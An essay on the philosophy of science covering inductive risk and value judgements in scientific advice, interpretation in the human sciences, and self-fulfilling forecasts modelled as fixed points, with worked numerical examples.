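Critics of the value-free ideal used to point out that scientists choose their problems and have human biases. The philosopher Richard Rudner thought these arguments were weak, since a defender could reply that the choice of a problem comes before the research and that scientists should try to reduce their biases. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, offered an argument about what scientists do as scientists ("qua" means "as"):

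- Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
- Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
- Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
- How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary moral sense of "bad".

We would want to be very sure before accepting the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

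A calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs 9, wrongly rejecting it costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the hypothesis is true, the average costs are:

accepting: 9 × (1 − p)
rejecting: 1 × p

If p is 0.8, accepting costs 1.8 on average and rejecting costs 0.8, so it is better to reject, even though the hypothesis is probably true. The two costs are equal when p is 0.9, so it is worth accepting the hypothesis only above that. In general:

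threshold = cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If we reverse the costs, the threshold falls to 0.1. Only the ratio between the costs matters, so costs of 90 and 10 would also give a threshold of 0.9. Two scientists who agree that the probability is 0.5 can therefore disagree about whether to accept the hypothesis without either being mistaken about the evidence.

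Inductive risk is the chance of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Douglas traces the term to Carl Hempel. Wavell, writing in *Zygon*, objects that Rudner's argument covers only applied science and does not show that moral considerations affect what scientists accept when they only want to advance knowledge. Hempel similarly thought that the goals of science should set the standard of evidence when no particular action follows from accepting a hypothesis. Douglas agrees that some research, such as work on the coherence of atom beams, has no foreseeable consequences outside its own field, but she adds that such research is becoming a minority.

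### Leaving the decision to others

The low threshold in the calculation reveals a problem with the word "accept". Suppose engineers think there is a 15% chance that a bridge is unsafe. If wrongly calling it safe would be nine times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, they should "accept" that it is unsafe and close it, even though they believe it is probably safe.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner by distinguishing accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. Suppose tests give a probability of 0.95 that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A vet vaccinating pet monkeys might need a probability of 0.9, while a doctor vaccinating children might need 0.99. The vet should use the batch and the doctor should not. If a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis on behalf of both, one of them will get bad advice. Choosing the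 strictest standard does not help, because it is wrong for everyone who could safely use a lower one. The problem is worse for a law of nature, which people may use in countless decisions with different consequences.

Jeffrey concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people apply their own values.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 has accepted another hypothesis, about that probability. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, so does determining a probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, for the same reasons. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view requires a satisfactory theory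 of how evidence supports hypotheses, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

Jeffrey's answer works better for beliefs than for reports. Someone can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. But a scientist who publishes the figure has to decide when to stop checking it, and a mistake could harm someone. How much this matters depends on the size of the possible error. If the figure should have been 94%, neither the vet nor the doctor would have acted differently. If the evidence is so thin that any figure from 50% to 99% would be reasonable, the scientist's choice could determine what both of them do.

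Jeffrey's proposal does not eliminate value judgements from scientific advice, but it can make them matter much less. Advisers often have to fit their results into a form that other people have chosen. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that they therefore have to make value judgements for practical reasons, even though critics were right about some faults in Rudner's original argument.

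### Tumours on a slide

Douglas argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they accept or reject a final hypothesis. Her main example is research on whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years and then examined their livers. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

One choice was the level of statistical significance. At the usual 5% level, researchers see a "significant" effect in about one in twenty tests of a chemical that does nothing. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms tend to lead to unnecessary regulation, while missed effects tend to leave the public exposed. Testing more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites an estimate that a two-year study of only 200 costs about $3 million.

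Another choice was what to count as a tumour. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times. The published version of Douglas's article gives these results for rats that received no dioxin and rats that received a middle dose of 10 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day:

| Reading of the slides | No dioxin | Middle dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, in the original study | 9 of 86 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 points |
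| 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 16 of 86 (19%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 35 points |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 of 86 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 16 points |

The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading could not agree on many of the slides, so they voted, and called a majority of four a consensus. Maine relaxed its regulations after their report. Douglas argues that pathologists facing a borderline growth should consider what would happen if they were wrong. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help prevent bias, but it could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

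The slides show that values could have affected the counts, but not that they did. The 1990 pathologists used a newer system for classifying growths, which may account for much of the difference. All three groups found significantly more tumours at the middle dose than in rats that received no dioxin. The pathologists' values therefore did not determine the answer to the basic question of whether this dose produced tumours in rats.

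The evidence left more room for disagreement about low doses. At a tenth of the middle dose, none of the readings showed a significant increase in tumours. This could mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold. Eight of the nine livers with tumours in the 1990 reading of the middle dose also showed acute damage, so perhaps the tumours arose only because damaged livers had to regrow their cells. But if the low dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would on average contain only half an extra case, too few for the study to detect. Countries that assumed a threshold permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

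Douglas thinks values should help determine how much uncertainty to tolerate, but should not count as evidence. A preference for cheap regulation, for example, is not evidence that dioxin is harmless. She also thinks the influence of values should shrink as the evidence improves, because there is little reason to consider the consequences of error when there is almost no chance of it.

### Saying less to be more certain

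Betz replies that scientists can avoid these choices by hedging. Douglas's argument assumes that toxicologists must say either that dioxin has a threshold or that it does not, but they could say that the study is compatible with both. They could also report all three readings of the slides, or say what follows from each model of low doses.

Douglas responds, in a later book that Betz quotes, that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and someone has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Rudner's answer to the proposal about probabilities is similar. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic. The weakened claim could still be false, but nobody has any practical reason to worry about that.

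The formula for the threshold helps show why this works. If a claim has a probability of 0.999999, it is worth accepting unless a wrong acceptance would be about a million times as bad as a wrong rejection. People with very different values can therefore accept it. Values still affect the threshold, but almost never enough to change the result.

Hedging makes these claims more certain but less informative. It is beyond reasonable doubt that dioxin may or may not have a threshold, but a regulator still has to choose a limit. Betz thinks this is right, because it lets regulators decide how cautious to be. Advisers also have to choose which true hedged claims to include in a short summary. One accurate summary could lead with the possibility of harm, and another with the possibility that low doses are safe. Selecting facts because they matter to people is only relevance to values in Weber's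 sense, but a one-sided selection can mislead readers even if every claim in it is true.

Betz's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives its authors guidance on describing uncertainty. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, which range from barely understanding a process, in which case scientists should say so, to being able to give a full probability distribution. In between, scientists may know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, or only its order of magnitude. For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the panel and found that they treat value-freedom as an ideal.

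Even this system requires some choices. In the panel's vocabulary, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "likely" means at least 66%. An author whose best estimate is "about 90%" has to choose between the two, and a reader may react differently to each, so the choice has a real but limited effect. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities that scientists derive from climate models. Parker does not think this argument is entirely wrong, but objects that it exaggerates their influence.

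Betz does not claim to have proved that science should be value-free. He concedes that scientists may lack the time and money to find every uncertainty, and that some people think cautious advice leads to worse decisions, though he finds little evidence for this. *To hedge or not to hedge* defends hedging on the narrower grounds that people should justify public decisions by standards they share. Scientists should therefore hedge when an unhedged claim would depend on standards that are not widely shared. On this view, nobody needs to hedge the claim that plutonium is toxic, but toxicologists should hedge a claim about low doses of dioxin if it depends on how they weigh public health against the cost of regulation.

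### Concepts that describe and evaluate

Values also enter science in a way that hedging does not address, as Betz acknowledges. Some concepts both describe and evaluate. Calling someone cruel describes their behaviour and also criticises them. Philosophers call these thick concepts, and many appear in science, including health, poverty and well-being.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for a causal or statistical claim in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. An example is the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Psychologists who study well-being define it in three main ways: as a balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

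The definition of well-being can change a study's result. Suppose a commuter hates the traffic every morning but puts up with it to live near a city they love. The commute may lower their well-being if well-being is a balance of emotions, but leave it unchanged if well-being is satisfaction with life. Sometimes a definition determines the result in advance. A psychologist who believes that only virtuous people can flourish, and builds this into a questionnaire, will find that a community of sociopaths has low well-being.

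The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could separate the two parts of such concepts by estimating how far someone meets a standard without endorsing that standard. On this approach, the finding about commuters becomes a conditional claim: "If well-being is a favourable balance of emotions, long commutes are associated with lower well-being." People who reject the definition can still accept this claim.

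Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose the definition. Ordinary people disagree about what well-being is, so scientists have no common view to adopt. They cannot study every definition either, since some religious traditions identify well-being with knowledge of God. If philosophers or the public choose the definition, scientists will have to keep going back to them, because new value questions arise throughout the research. Researchers studying children, for example, may have to decide what counts as healthy parental involvement. Alexandrova adds that scientists learn things that should inform these choices. Psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

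These are good reasons for scientists to take part in choosing definitions, but they don't refute Nagel. Choosing which definition to study is much like choosing a topic, which almost everyone agrees may depend on values. Once the choice is explicit, everyone can accept the result, as with the critical speed for traffic waves. It becomes a problem when someone drops the condition and announces that commuting is bad for people. Alexandrova quotes a British Treasury economist who exclaimed, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" People who talk like this may not notice they have made a value judgement.

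Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims. Researchers should uncover the value judgements in their methods, check whether the results hold despite disagreements about those judgements, and consult the people concerned. The second rule is especially useful because researchers can apply it without settling what well-being is. If long commutes are associated with worse moods, lower satisfaction and less flourishing, then they are associated with lower well-being on all three definitions. If the definitions give different results, researchers can report the difference.

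### Criticism from people with different values

Longino locates objectivity in scientific communities rather than individuals. In a summary that Alexandrova quotes, Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, whether the liver tumours are evidence for a safe dose of dioxin depends on whether one assumes that liver damage caused them. Someone who shares an assumption may not notice it, so people with other perspectives need to criticise it.

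For Longino, a community needs four things for such criticism to work:

- places where people can publish and discuss criticism;
- a willingness to change in response to it;
- public standards by which people can judge theories and methods;
- equality of intellectual authority, so that nobody wins an argument through status alone.

On this view, values do not make a result less objective if it has survived criticism from people who do not share them. The dioxin readings offer some support for this. A chemical company, a government agency and the paper industry had very different interests, yet the pathologists who worked for them all found extra tumours at the middle dose. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement among groups with shared interests would be. But criticism helps only if someone has the means to find the error, and all three readings used the same rats and slides, so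 they could not have revealed a fault in the original experiment.

Alexandrova argues that criticism in general is also too vague a remedy for mixed claims. Researchers on well-being already use many definitions, but they often choose one because it is convenient or because their discipline has always used it. Colleagues may then criticise the statistics without asking whether the definition is good. This is a reason for critics to ask moral questions as well, but it leaves the rest of Longino's account intact.

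### Is modelling a complex system always ethical?

Paul Cilliers and the philosopher Minka Woermann make a broader claim than Rudner or Douglas, that ethics is part of all knowledge of complex systems. In *The ethics of complexity and the complexity of ethics*, Woermann and Cilliers (2012) describe ethics as helping to constitute knowledge, rather than as a set of rules about right action. In *The status and ethics of knowledge*, Woermann (2016) concludes that a theory of how we know complex things cannot be value-free.

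Cilliers holds that every model of a complex system leaves something out, and that nobody has a neutral position from which to decide what. Cilliers and Preiser (2010), in *Complexity, Difference and Identity*, infer from this that modellers have to make choices, and that these choices always involve "normative elements". They apply this to all complex phenomena, including those that do not involve people.

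Cilliers uses the word "ethics" in what he calls a "rather lean sense", for choices that we cannot avoid and cannot justify scientifically or objectively. He does not mean being nice or following social norms. If a calculation could settle the matter, there would be nothing to choose. He calls such choices ethical partly because people cannot pass responsibility for them to something else. A manager who sells a company's shares on an algorithm's recommendation is still responsible for the sale, because the manager decided to trust the algorithm.

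In this sense, modelling a complex system probably always has an ethical element, though perhaps a very small one. When Hodgkin and Huxley settled for the fourth power in their equations, they could not determine from their data whether a better fit was worth the extra work, so they had to decide and were responsible for the decision.

But no moral or political value seems to have influenced this choice. They wanted equations that were accurate enough and not too complicated, which people with any politics could want. A choice also need not rest on values at all. Betz points out that a scientist facing an arbitrary choice could roll a die, and it is unclear what moral view that would express. The lean sense of "ethical" therefore doesn't support the claim that moral or political values shape every result.

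Cilliers moves towards the stronger claim when he says that these choices ultimately translate into a system of values. His example is a business that decides to put profit first. This is plausible for a business, because the decision helps determine what kind of organisation it becomes, whereas choosing a critical speed for a map of past traffic does not change the traffic.

A modelling choice becomes moral in the ordinary sense when it could affect how people fare. Suppose engineers model a motorway but leave out the surrounding streets. They find that closing a junction would prevent jams, so they recommend closing it, and cars then queue outside people's homes. The model left out the people harmed by the closure, and the engineers should have considered this before making a recommendation. This is a case of inductive risk. The risk depends on how people will use the model, and it would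 arise even if the system were simple, as it does in Rudner's example of belt buckles.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about artificial neural networks. It argues that how precise an explanation should be depends on what the interpreter wants. Someone who only needs to monitor or steer the network may manage with a less faithful explanation, so the ideal explanation is "inherently value-laden". Values help determine which explanation is best for a purpose, but it does not follow that they affect how closely a given explanation matches what the network computes. Values matter more when an engineer has to decide whether the match is close enough to let the network work unsupervised, because a mistake could then hurt someone.

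The same work concludes from the difficulty of keeping values out of science that the value-free ideal is unattainable and probably undesirable. But an ideal can be good even if nobody fully achieves it. Surveyors, for example, try to eliminate measurement errors that they know they can only reduce. Dressel's *Inductive risk* formulates the value-free ideal in this way, as a demand that scientists avoid significant moral and political judgements as far as possible when they make genuinely scientific choices.

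### Which influences are legitimate?

In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) report that philosophers who study values in science generally agree that values necessarily play a role in its core areas. They argue that the important question now is how to distinguish legitimate influences from illegitimate ones, and they call this the new demarcation problem, after the old problem of distinguishing science from pseudoscience.

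A company that hides unfavourable results has done something wrong, whatever its reasons. Douglas's distinction between evidence and the tolerance of uncertainty also rules out wishful thinking, but the distinction does not settle every case. Suppose a growth on a slide has an even chance of being a tumour. One pathologist thinks a false alarm would be nine times as bad as a missed tumour, because unnecessary regulation would close factories. By the earlier formula, this pathologist should count the growth as a tumour only if the probability is above 0.9. Another pathologist thinks a missed tumour would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and should count the growth as a tumour if the probability is above 0.1. The first will record no tumour and the second will record one, although both have followed Rudner's rule correctly.

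Deciding between them requires a view about whose values should count. If the first pathologist works for the company that owns the factories, most people would object that the company has given too little weight to harm to others. If the pathologist followed only personal convictions, they might object instead that pathologists were not elected to decide how much cancer to risk for the sake of jobs.

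Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, revives much of the value-free ideal and holds that moral and political values should have as little influence as possible when scientists accept or reject claims, even if nobody can exclude them completely. Stamenkovic argues that critics have not adequately answered the original reasons for the ideal, which were to protect the truth of scientific knowledge, the autonomy of people who use it and public trust. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"?* (2022) examines fifty years of environmental and health policy and questions whether a single test could work for every kind of scientific advice.

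One test will probably not replace judgement, but researchers can often make the judgement less important. The two pathologists could record how many growths are clearly tumours, how many clearly are not, and how many are uncertain. A regulator could then see how far the result depends on the uncertain ones. Rudner himself thought objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and this is a practical way to do it. It works less well when a study involves hundreds of small choices, because nobody can report the result of every combination, so someone has to decide which choices are important enough to mention.

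## What changes when the interpreter belongs to the system being interpreted?

The pathologists who disagreed about the dioxin slides could not change the tumours by counting them, but researchers who study people can change their subjects, because the subjects can read the results and act on them. Some philosophers have concluded that the study of people requires understanding rather than explanation, and others that no account of people can be correct, because giving the account changes them.

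### Explaining nature and understanding people

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) thought that the natural sciences mainly look for causal laws, while the human sciences (the humanities and social sciences) try to understand what people's actions and works mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) dates the contrast to an 1894 essay, in which he wrote that we explain "through purely intellectual processes" but understand with all the powers of the mind. This kind of understanding is close to what the earlier sections called interpretation. For Strevens, by contrast, understanding means grasping a correct explanation.

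Suppose a lorry driver on a British motorway flashes the headlights just after another lorry overtakes him. A physiologist could explain how the driver's nerves and muscles worked the switch, but to understand the flash, one has to know that lorry drivers use it to tell each other there is room to pull in.

Dilthey thought we know human life more directly than we know nature. Physicists have to guess at hidden elements, such as atoms, and work out how they are connected. In our own lives we experience the connections themselves, as when an insult makes us angry and we want to reply. He therefore objected to psychologists who split experience into simple impressions and then hypothesized about how these combine.

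Dilthey did not rule out causal explanation. He thought there might be causal laws of economic growth or literary development, though not of human progress as a whole. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus objected that Dilthey's own psychology still relied on hypotheses and barely differed from the kind he criticised. Dilthey replied that he had only wanted to keep hypotheses out of psychology's foundations.

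This reply is weak, because people can be wrong about the connections they feel. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. By 1900 Dilthey had given up the idea that inner experience is enough, and held that we have to understand ourselves the way other people understand us, from what we say and do.

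### Starting in the middle

Hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, has a long history in theology and law, where people have to agree on what a text means. In the traditional form of the hermeneutic circle, a reader needs to understand the parts of a text to understand the whole, but also needs some idea of the whole to understand the parts.

The same thing happens on the motorway. After the flash, the other lorry pulls in and its driver briefly flicks the indicators left and right. This looks like a mistake on its own, but as part of the exchange it is a thank-you, and reading it that way supports reading the flash as an invitation.

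The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks we cannot get out of this circle. If someone rejects our reading of one expression, we can only point to other expressions, which they would also have to read our way. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he concludes that we eventually have to appeal to a shared understanding of the language involved.

Readings can fail, so the circle is less serious than it would be if every reading could support itself. In some countries, flashing headlights means "get out of my way". A visitor who reads the British flash this way will expect the overtaking lorry to stay out, and will keep being wrong, because the visitor's reading does not affect where the lorry goes. A scholar with a few pages in a dead language has a harder time testing a reading, because two incompatible readings may fit everything that survives and nobody is left to ask.

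The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that interpreters need prior judgements to begin. He called these prejudices, without implying that they are false. The visitor has to start with some idea of what drivers try to tell each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics*, Gadamer thought the Enlightenment was right to tell people to use their own reason, but wrong to infer that tradition cannot be a source of truth. He also thought that nobody can become aware of all their prejudices, and that this applies to scientists when they choose questions and form hypotheses.

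Gadamer is right that every inquiry starts from prior judgements, but we can still test any one of them while relying on the others. He encouraged people to broaden their outlook by engaging with unfamiliar texts and traditions, but he gives less help with deciding which judgements to keep. Drivers learn what a flash means from other drivers, but Resnick's students had also picked up from somewhere the mistaken belief that every traffic jam needs a seed.

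### People who interpret themselves

A physicist who reads a dial relies on prior judgements too, so the hermeneutic circle alone doesn't distinguish the study of people from physics. Taylor also claims that how people interpret themselves is part of what they are.

Emotions best show how an interpretation can change the thing interpreted. A driver who feels ashamed of cutting in front of someone must see the manoeuvre as shameful. If the driver comes to believe it was the only way to avoid a collision, the shame gives way to relief or regret. A headache doesn't depend on the sufferer's opinion of it in this way. Taylor holds that the meanings things have for a person do not exist independently of how that person interprets them. *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* argues that people also change when they become clearer about themselves, so that self-knowledge "changes the object known".

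This is convincing for shame and many other feelings, but it does not mean that people are whatever they think they are. Taylor says that people can deceive themselves and repress what they feel, and someone can only be deceived about a feeling if there is a fact about it to get wrong. The change also does not make true earlier accounts false. If the driver was ashamed on Monday and stopped being ashamed on Tuesday after thinking it over, "the driver was ashamed on Monday" is still true on Wednesday.

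### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s many philosophers held that giving someone's reason for an action is quite different from giving its cause. They argued that a reason shows why the action made sense to the person, whereas a cause has to fall under a law, and there seem to be no strict laws connecting reasons with actions.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that a reason can be a cause. Suppose the lorry driver wanted to let the other lorry in, but was also annoyed with a slow caravan ahead. Either reason would make sense of the flash, but the driver may have flashed only to help the other lorry. Davidson saw no good way to explain this "only" except by saying that the wish to help caused the flash and the annoyance did not.

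Davidson agreed that causation requires laws, but argued that the laws need not use the words in which we report the causes. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, nobody expects a law about pages 5 and 13. Similarly, laws of physics or physiology might cover the driver's action even though there is no law about lorry drivers who want to be helpful.

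On this view, understanding and explaining do not compete. Interpretation identifies a person's reasons, and a causal claim picks out the ones that moved the person to act. Woodward's test of what would have been different after an intervention can help with the causal claim. If the driver would not have flashed at the caravan with no other lorry nearby, annoyance was not enough to make the driver flash.

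Davidson also found a gap in his own account. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves the climber so much that the rope slips. The climber's wish and belief caused the slip, but the climber did not let go on purpose or for a reason. A reason therefore has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify that way exactly. His argument still shows that explaining an action by a reason involves causes, which is enough to reject a choice between understanding and explaining.

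### Concepts that change the people they describe

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens introduced the term "double hermeneutic" in 1976 to describe how social scientists interpret a world that its inhabitants have already interpreted, and how the inhabitants may then adopt the scientists' concepts. This does not happen in geology, because rocks cannot learn what geologists say about them. Couples considering marriage today, however, know that divorce is common, partly because researchers publish the figures. This knowledge may affect whether they marry and how they arrange their finances, and so may affect later figures.

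This is a causal claim, so researchers can ask how large the effect is in each case. Often they will find no effect, since most sociological concepts never spread beyond academic journals.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect" that can occur when experts classify people. Experts define a type of person, and others begin to treat those who fit the definition differently. Those people learn about the definition and change, either by conforming to it or by resisting it, and the experts then have to revise it. Hacking observed that a quark, by contrast, is not affected by being called a quark.

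His best-known case is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose a condition most of their colleagues had forgotten. The first patients had two or three personalities each. Within about a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become one of the expected symptoms.

The number of diagnoses alone could not show that patients had changed, because doctors may have become more willing to make the diagnosis. The change in symptoms is better evidence, although therapists who expect more personalities may also find more. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare patients who had heard of the condition with similar patients who had not.

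A classification can change what it classifies even if the thing classified is unaware of it. Farmers who class a plant as a weed and spray it year after year end up with weeds that resist the spray. People can also respond to the words of the account itself, so scientists studying them have one more effect to consider. Hacking called the people in his examples moving targets, but they can still be described correctly at a given time. For example, a historian could describe correctly how patients behaved in 1985 and explain their behavior partly by what they had read.

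### Putting the observer into the description

Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms. In the 1970s the physicist Heinz von Foerster, the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana and others applied it to the people who practise it, an approach that became known as second-order cybernetics. Bond's *Complexity*, a sympathetic account, gives its central principle as this: every explanation is made by one observer for another. On this view, a description is incomplete if it leaves out the person describing.

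Every explanation comes from someone, but it does not follow that explanations cannot be true. Bond draws that conclusion, arguing that because we know the world only through our senses, we have no direct access to reality and therefore cannot tell the truth about it, "and certainly not objectively". Hodgkin and Huxley knew the voltage inside an axon only through an electrode and a circuit, but their readings could still be correct. Perspectival realists accept that every account comes from a particular perspective, but they still hold that accounts can be true.

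Von Foerster pointed out in 1973 that a nerve cell's signals convey how strongly something stimulates the cell, but not what that something is. Cells in the eye and the ear send the same kind of electrical impulse, so the brain has to construct a world of colours and sounds. This is a good reason to think that perception involves a great deal of construction, but it can't show that correct descriptions of reality are impossible, because the argument relies on physiologists having described nerve cells correctly.

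Maturana's main argument concerned organisms. He held that a living system is open to matter and energy but closed in its operation, because its own structure determines how it responds to any disturbance. He inferred that organisms do not take in information. Bond notes that Cilliers disagreed, since he thought that a complex system must gather information about its environment and store it. Much of this dispute is about a word. If a nerve in a frog's eye fires more often when a fly is near, its firing makes it more probable that there is a fly:

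P(fly | firing) > P(fly)

The firing therefore carries information about flies in the statistical sense, and would do so even if the frog's own structure determined everything it did next.

Other claims in this tradition have weaker support. Saratxaga Arregi concludes in *Heinz von Foerster’s operational epistemology* that complexity belongs to descriptions and is not an object of science. But the cars in Nagoya stopped regardless of how anyone described the traffic. Laubichler traces doubts about the separation of observer and observed to relativity and quantum mechanics in *The Deep Co-Evolutionary Roots of Complexity*. In relativity, people moving at different speeds measure different times for the same process. But the theory's equations convert one measurement into the other, and a clock could replace each person, so this kind of observer has little to do with subjectivity.

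Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, whom Bond quotes, complain that an emphasis on the subjectivity of modelling led many in the movement to abandon mathematics. Von Foerster himself was interested in operations that act repeatedly on their own results. For example, repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number gives results that approach 1, and the square root of 1 is 1. Economists had already used this idea of a value that an operation leaves unchanged to study forecasters who belong to the system they forecast.

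### Forecasts that come true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not make economic forecasting possible. If people trust a forecast, they act on it, and their actions change the outcome. He thought this necessarily invalidated the forecast, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

Two papers challenged this conclusion in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied elections, in which some voters may join the side they expect to win and others may support the underdog. All three asked whether a forecaster could publish a forecast that matches the outcome it causes.

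Suppose that a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, and that the actual share is then:

outcome = 0.4 + 0.3p

A pollster who ignores this effect and publishes 0.4 will see the candidate win 0.52 of the vote. A correct forecast has to satisfy:

p = 0.4 + 0.3p
0.7p = 0.4
p ≈ 0.571

If the pollster publishes 0.571, the candidate gets 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.571 = 0.571. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

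The 1954 papers showed that a fixed point exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a single share of the vote, the proof uses the difference between the outcome and the forecast. Because a share must lie between 0 and 1, the outcome minus the forecast cannot be negative when the forecast is 0 or positive when the forecast is 1. This difference changes continuously with the forecast, so it must be zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. For several quantities at once, the proof uses a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

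Morgenstern's inference is therefore invalid. An account can change its object and still be correct, provided that it allows for the change.

Without the continuity condition, there may be no published forecast that comes true. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home if they expect to win, so that the outcome is 0.6 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.4 otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and any other forecast is too high. The pollster could still know this rule and use it to explain why every forecast fails.

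A jump does not always have this effect. If the outcome is 0.4 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.6 otherwise, then 0.4 and 0.6 are both correct forecasts. The pollster decides who wins by choosing between them, and cannot make that choice on the basis of accuracy.

### What the forecaster has to know

A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know exactly how people respond to the forecast, including how far they believe it. If voters in the first example respond only half as strongly as the pollster thinks, the outcome is 0.4 + 0.15p. The forecast of 0.571 then produces a share of 0.486, so the candidate misses the predicted majority. The correct forecast would have been 0.471.

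In Palacio-Vera's own model, whether publishing a forecast makes forecasting harder depends on how people respond to one another. People in the model can revise their expectations after mistakes. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like savers who join a bank run. In a group with many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe it. In a group of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast is possible.

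Critics have also attacked the assumption of continuity. The cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. He is strictly right, because nobody can cast 0.3 of a vote. But if people change their minds at different points, this matters little in a large electorate. With 1,000 voters in the first example, a forecast of 571 votes produces 571.3, an error of less than one vote. The objection is much stronger when many people react to the same threshold. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors consider continuous reactions so unlike real social behaviour that the result rarely applies.

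*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to an economy with uncertainty. Even if the model has no obvious jumps and the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a more philosophical criticism, that Simon's proof misses the point because the argument does not mainly depend on mathematics. This is partly right, because the theorem takes people's response to a forecast as given. Voters who read about the tendency to follow the polls may decide to stop following them. A forecaster would then need a new equation, and mathematics cannot guarantee that voters will ever settle into one way of responding.

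Correct public forecasts are still possible, since pollsters publish forecasts and some come true. The effect may also be small in practice. According to *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, there is surprisingly limited evidence on whether polls make people follow the majority.

### Models that change their own data

Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similar loops may arise when companies train language models on writing about earlier ones.

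A company usually responds to a change in its data by retraining its model. The pollster could do the same by publishing each outcome as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 0.4, the outcomes are 0.52, 0.556, 0.567 and 0.570. They approach 0.571 because each error is 0.3 times the previous one.

Retraining does not always find a fixed point that exists. If the outcome is 1 − p, the forecast 0.5 would be correct, but a pollster who starts with 0.2 gets 0.8, then 0.2 again, and so on forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if predictions influence the data weakly enough:

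sensitivity < γ/β

The sensitivity is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model. The number γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how strongly changes in the data affect the direction in which training adjusts the model. In the pollster's case, the sensitivity is 0.3, and γ/β is 1 if errors are squared.

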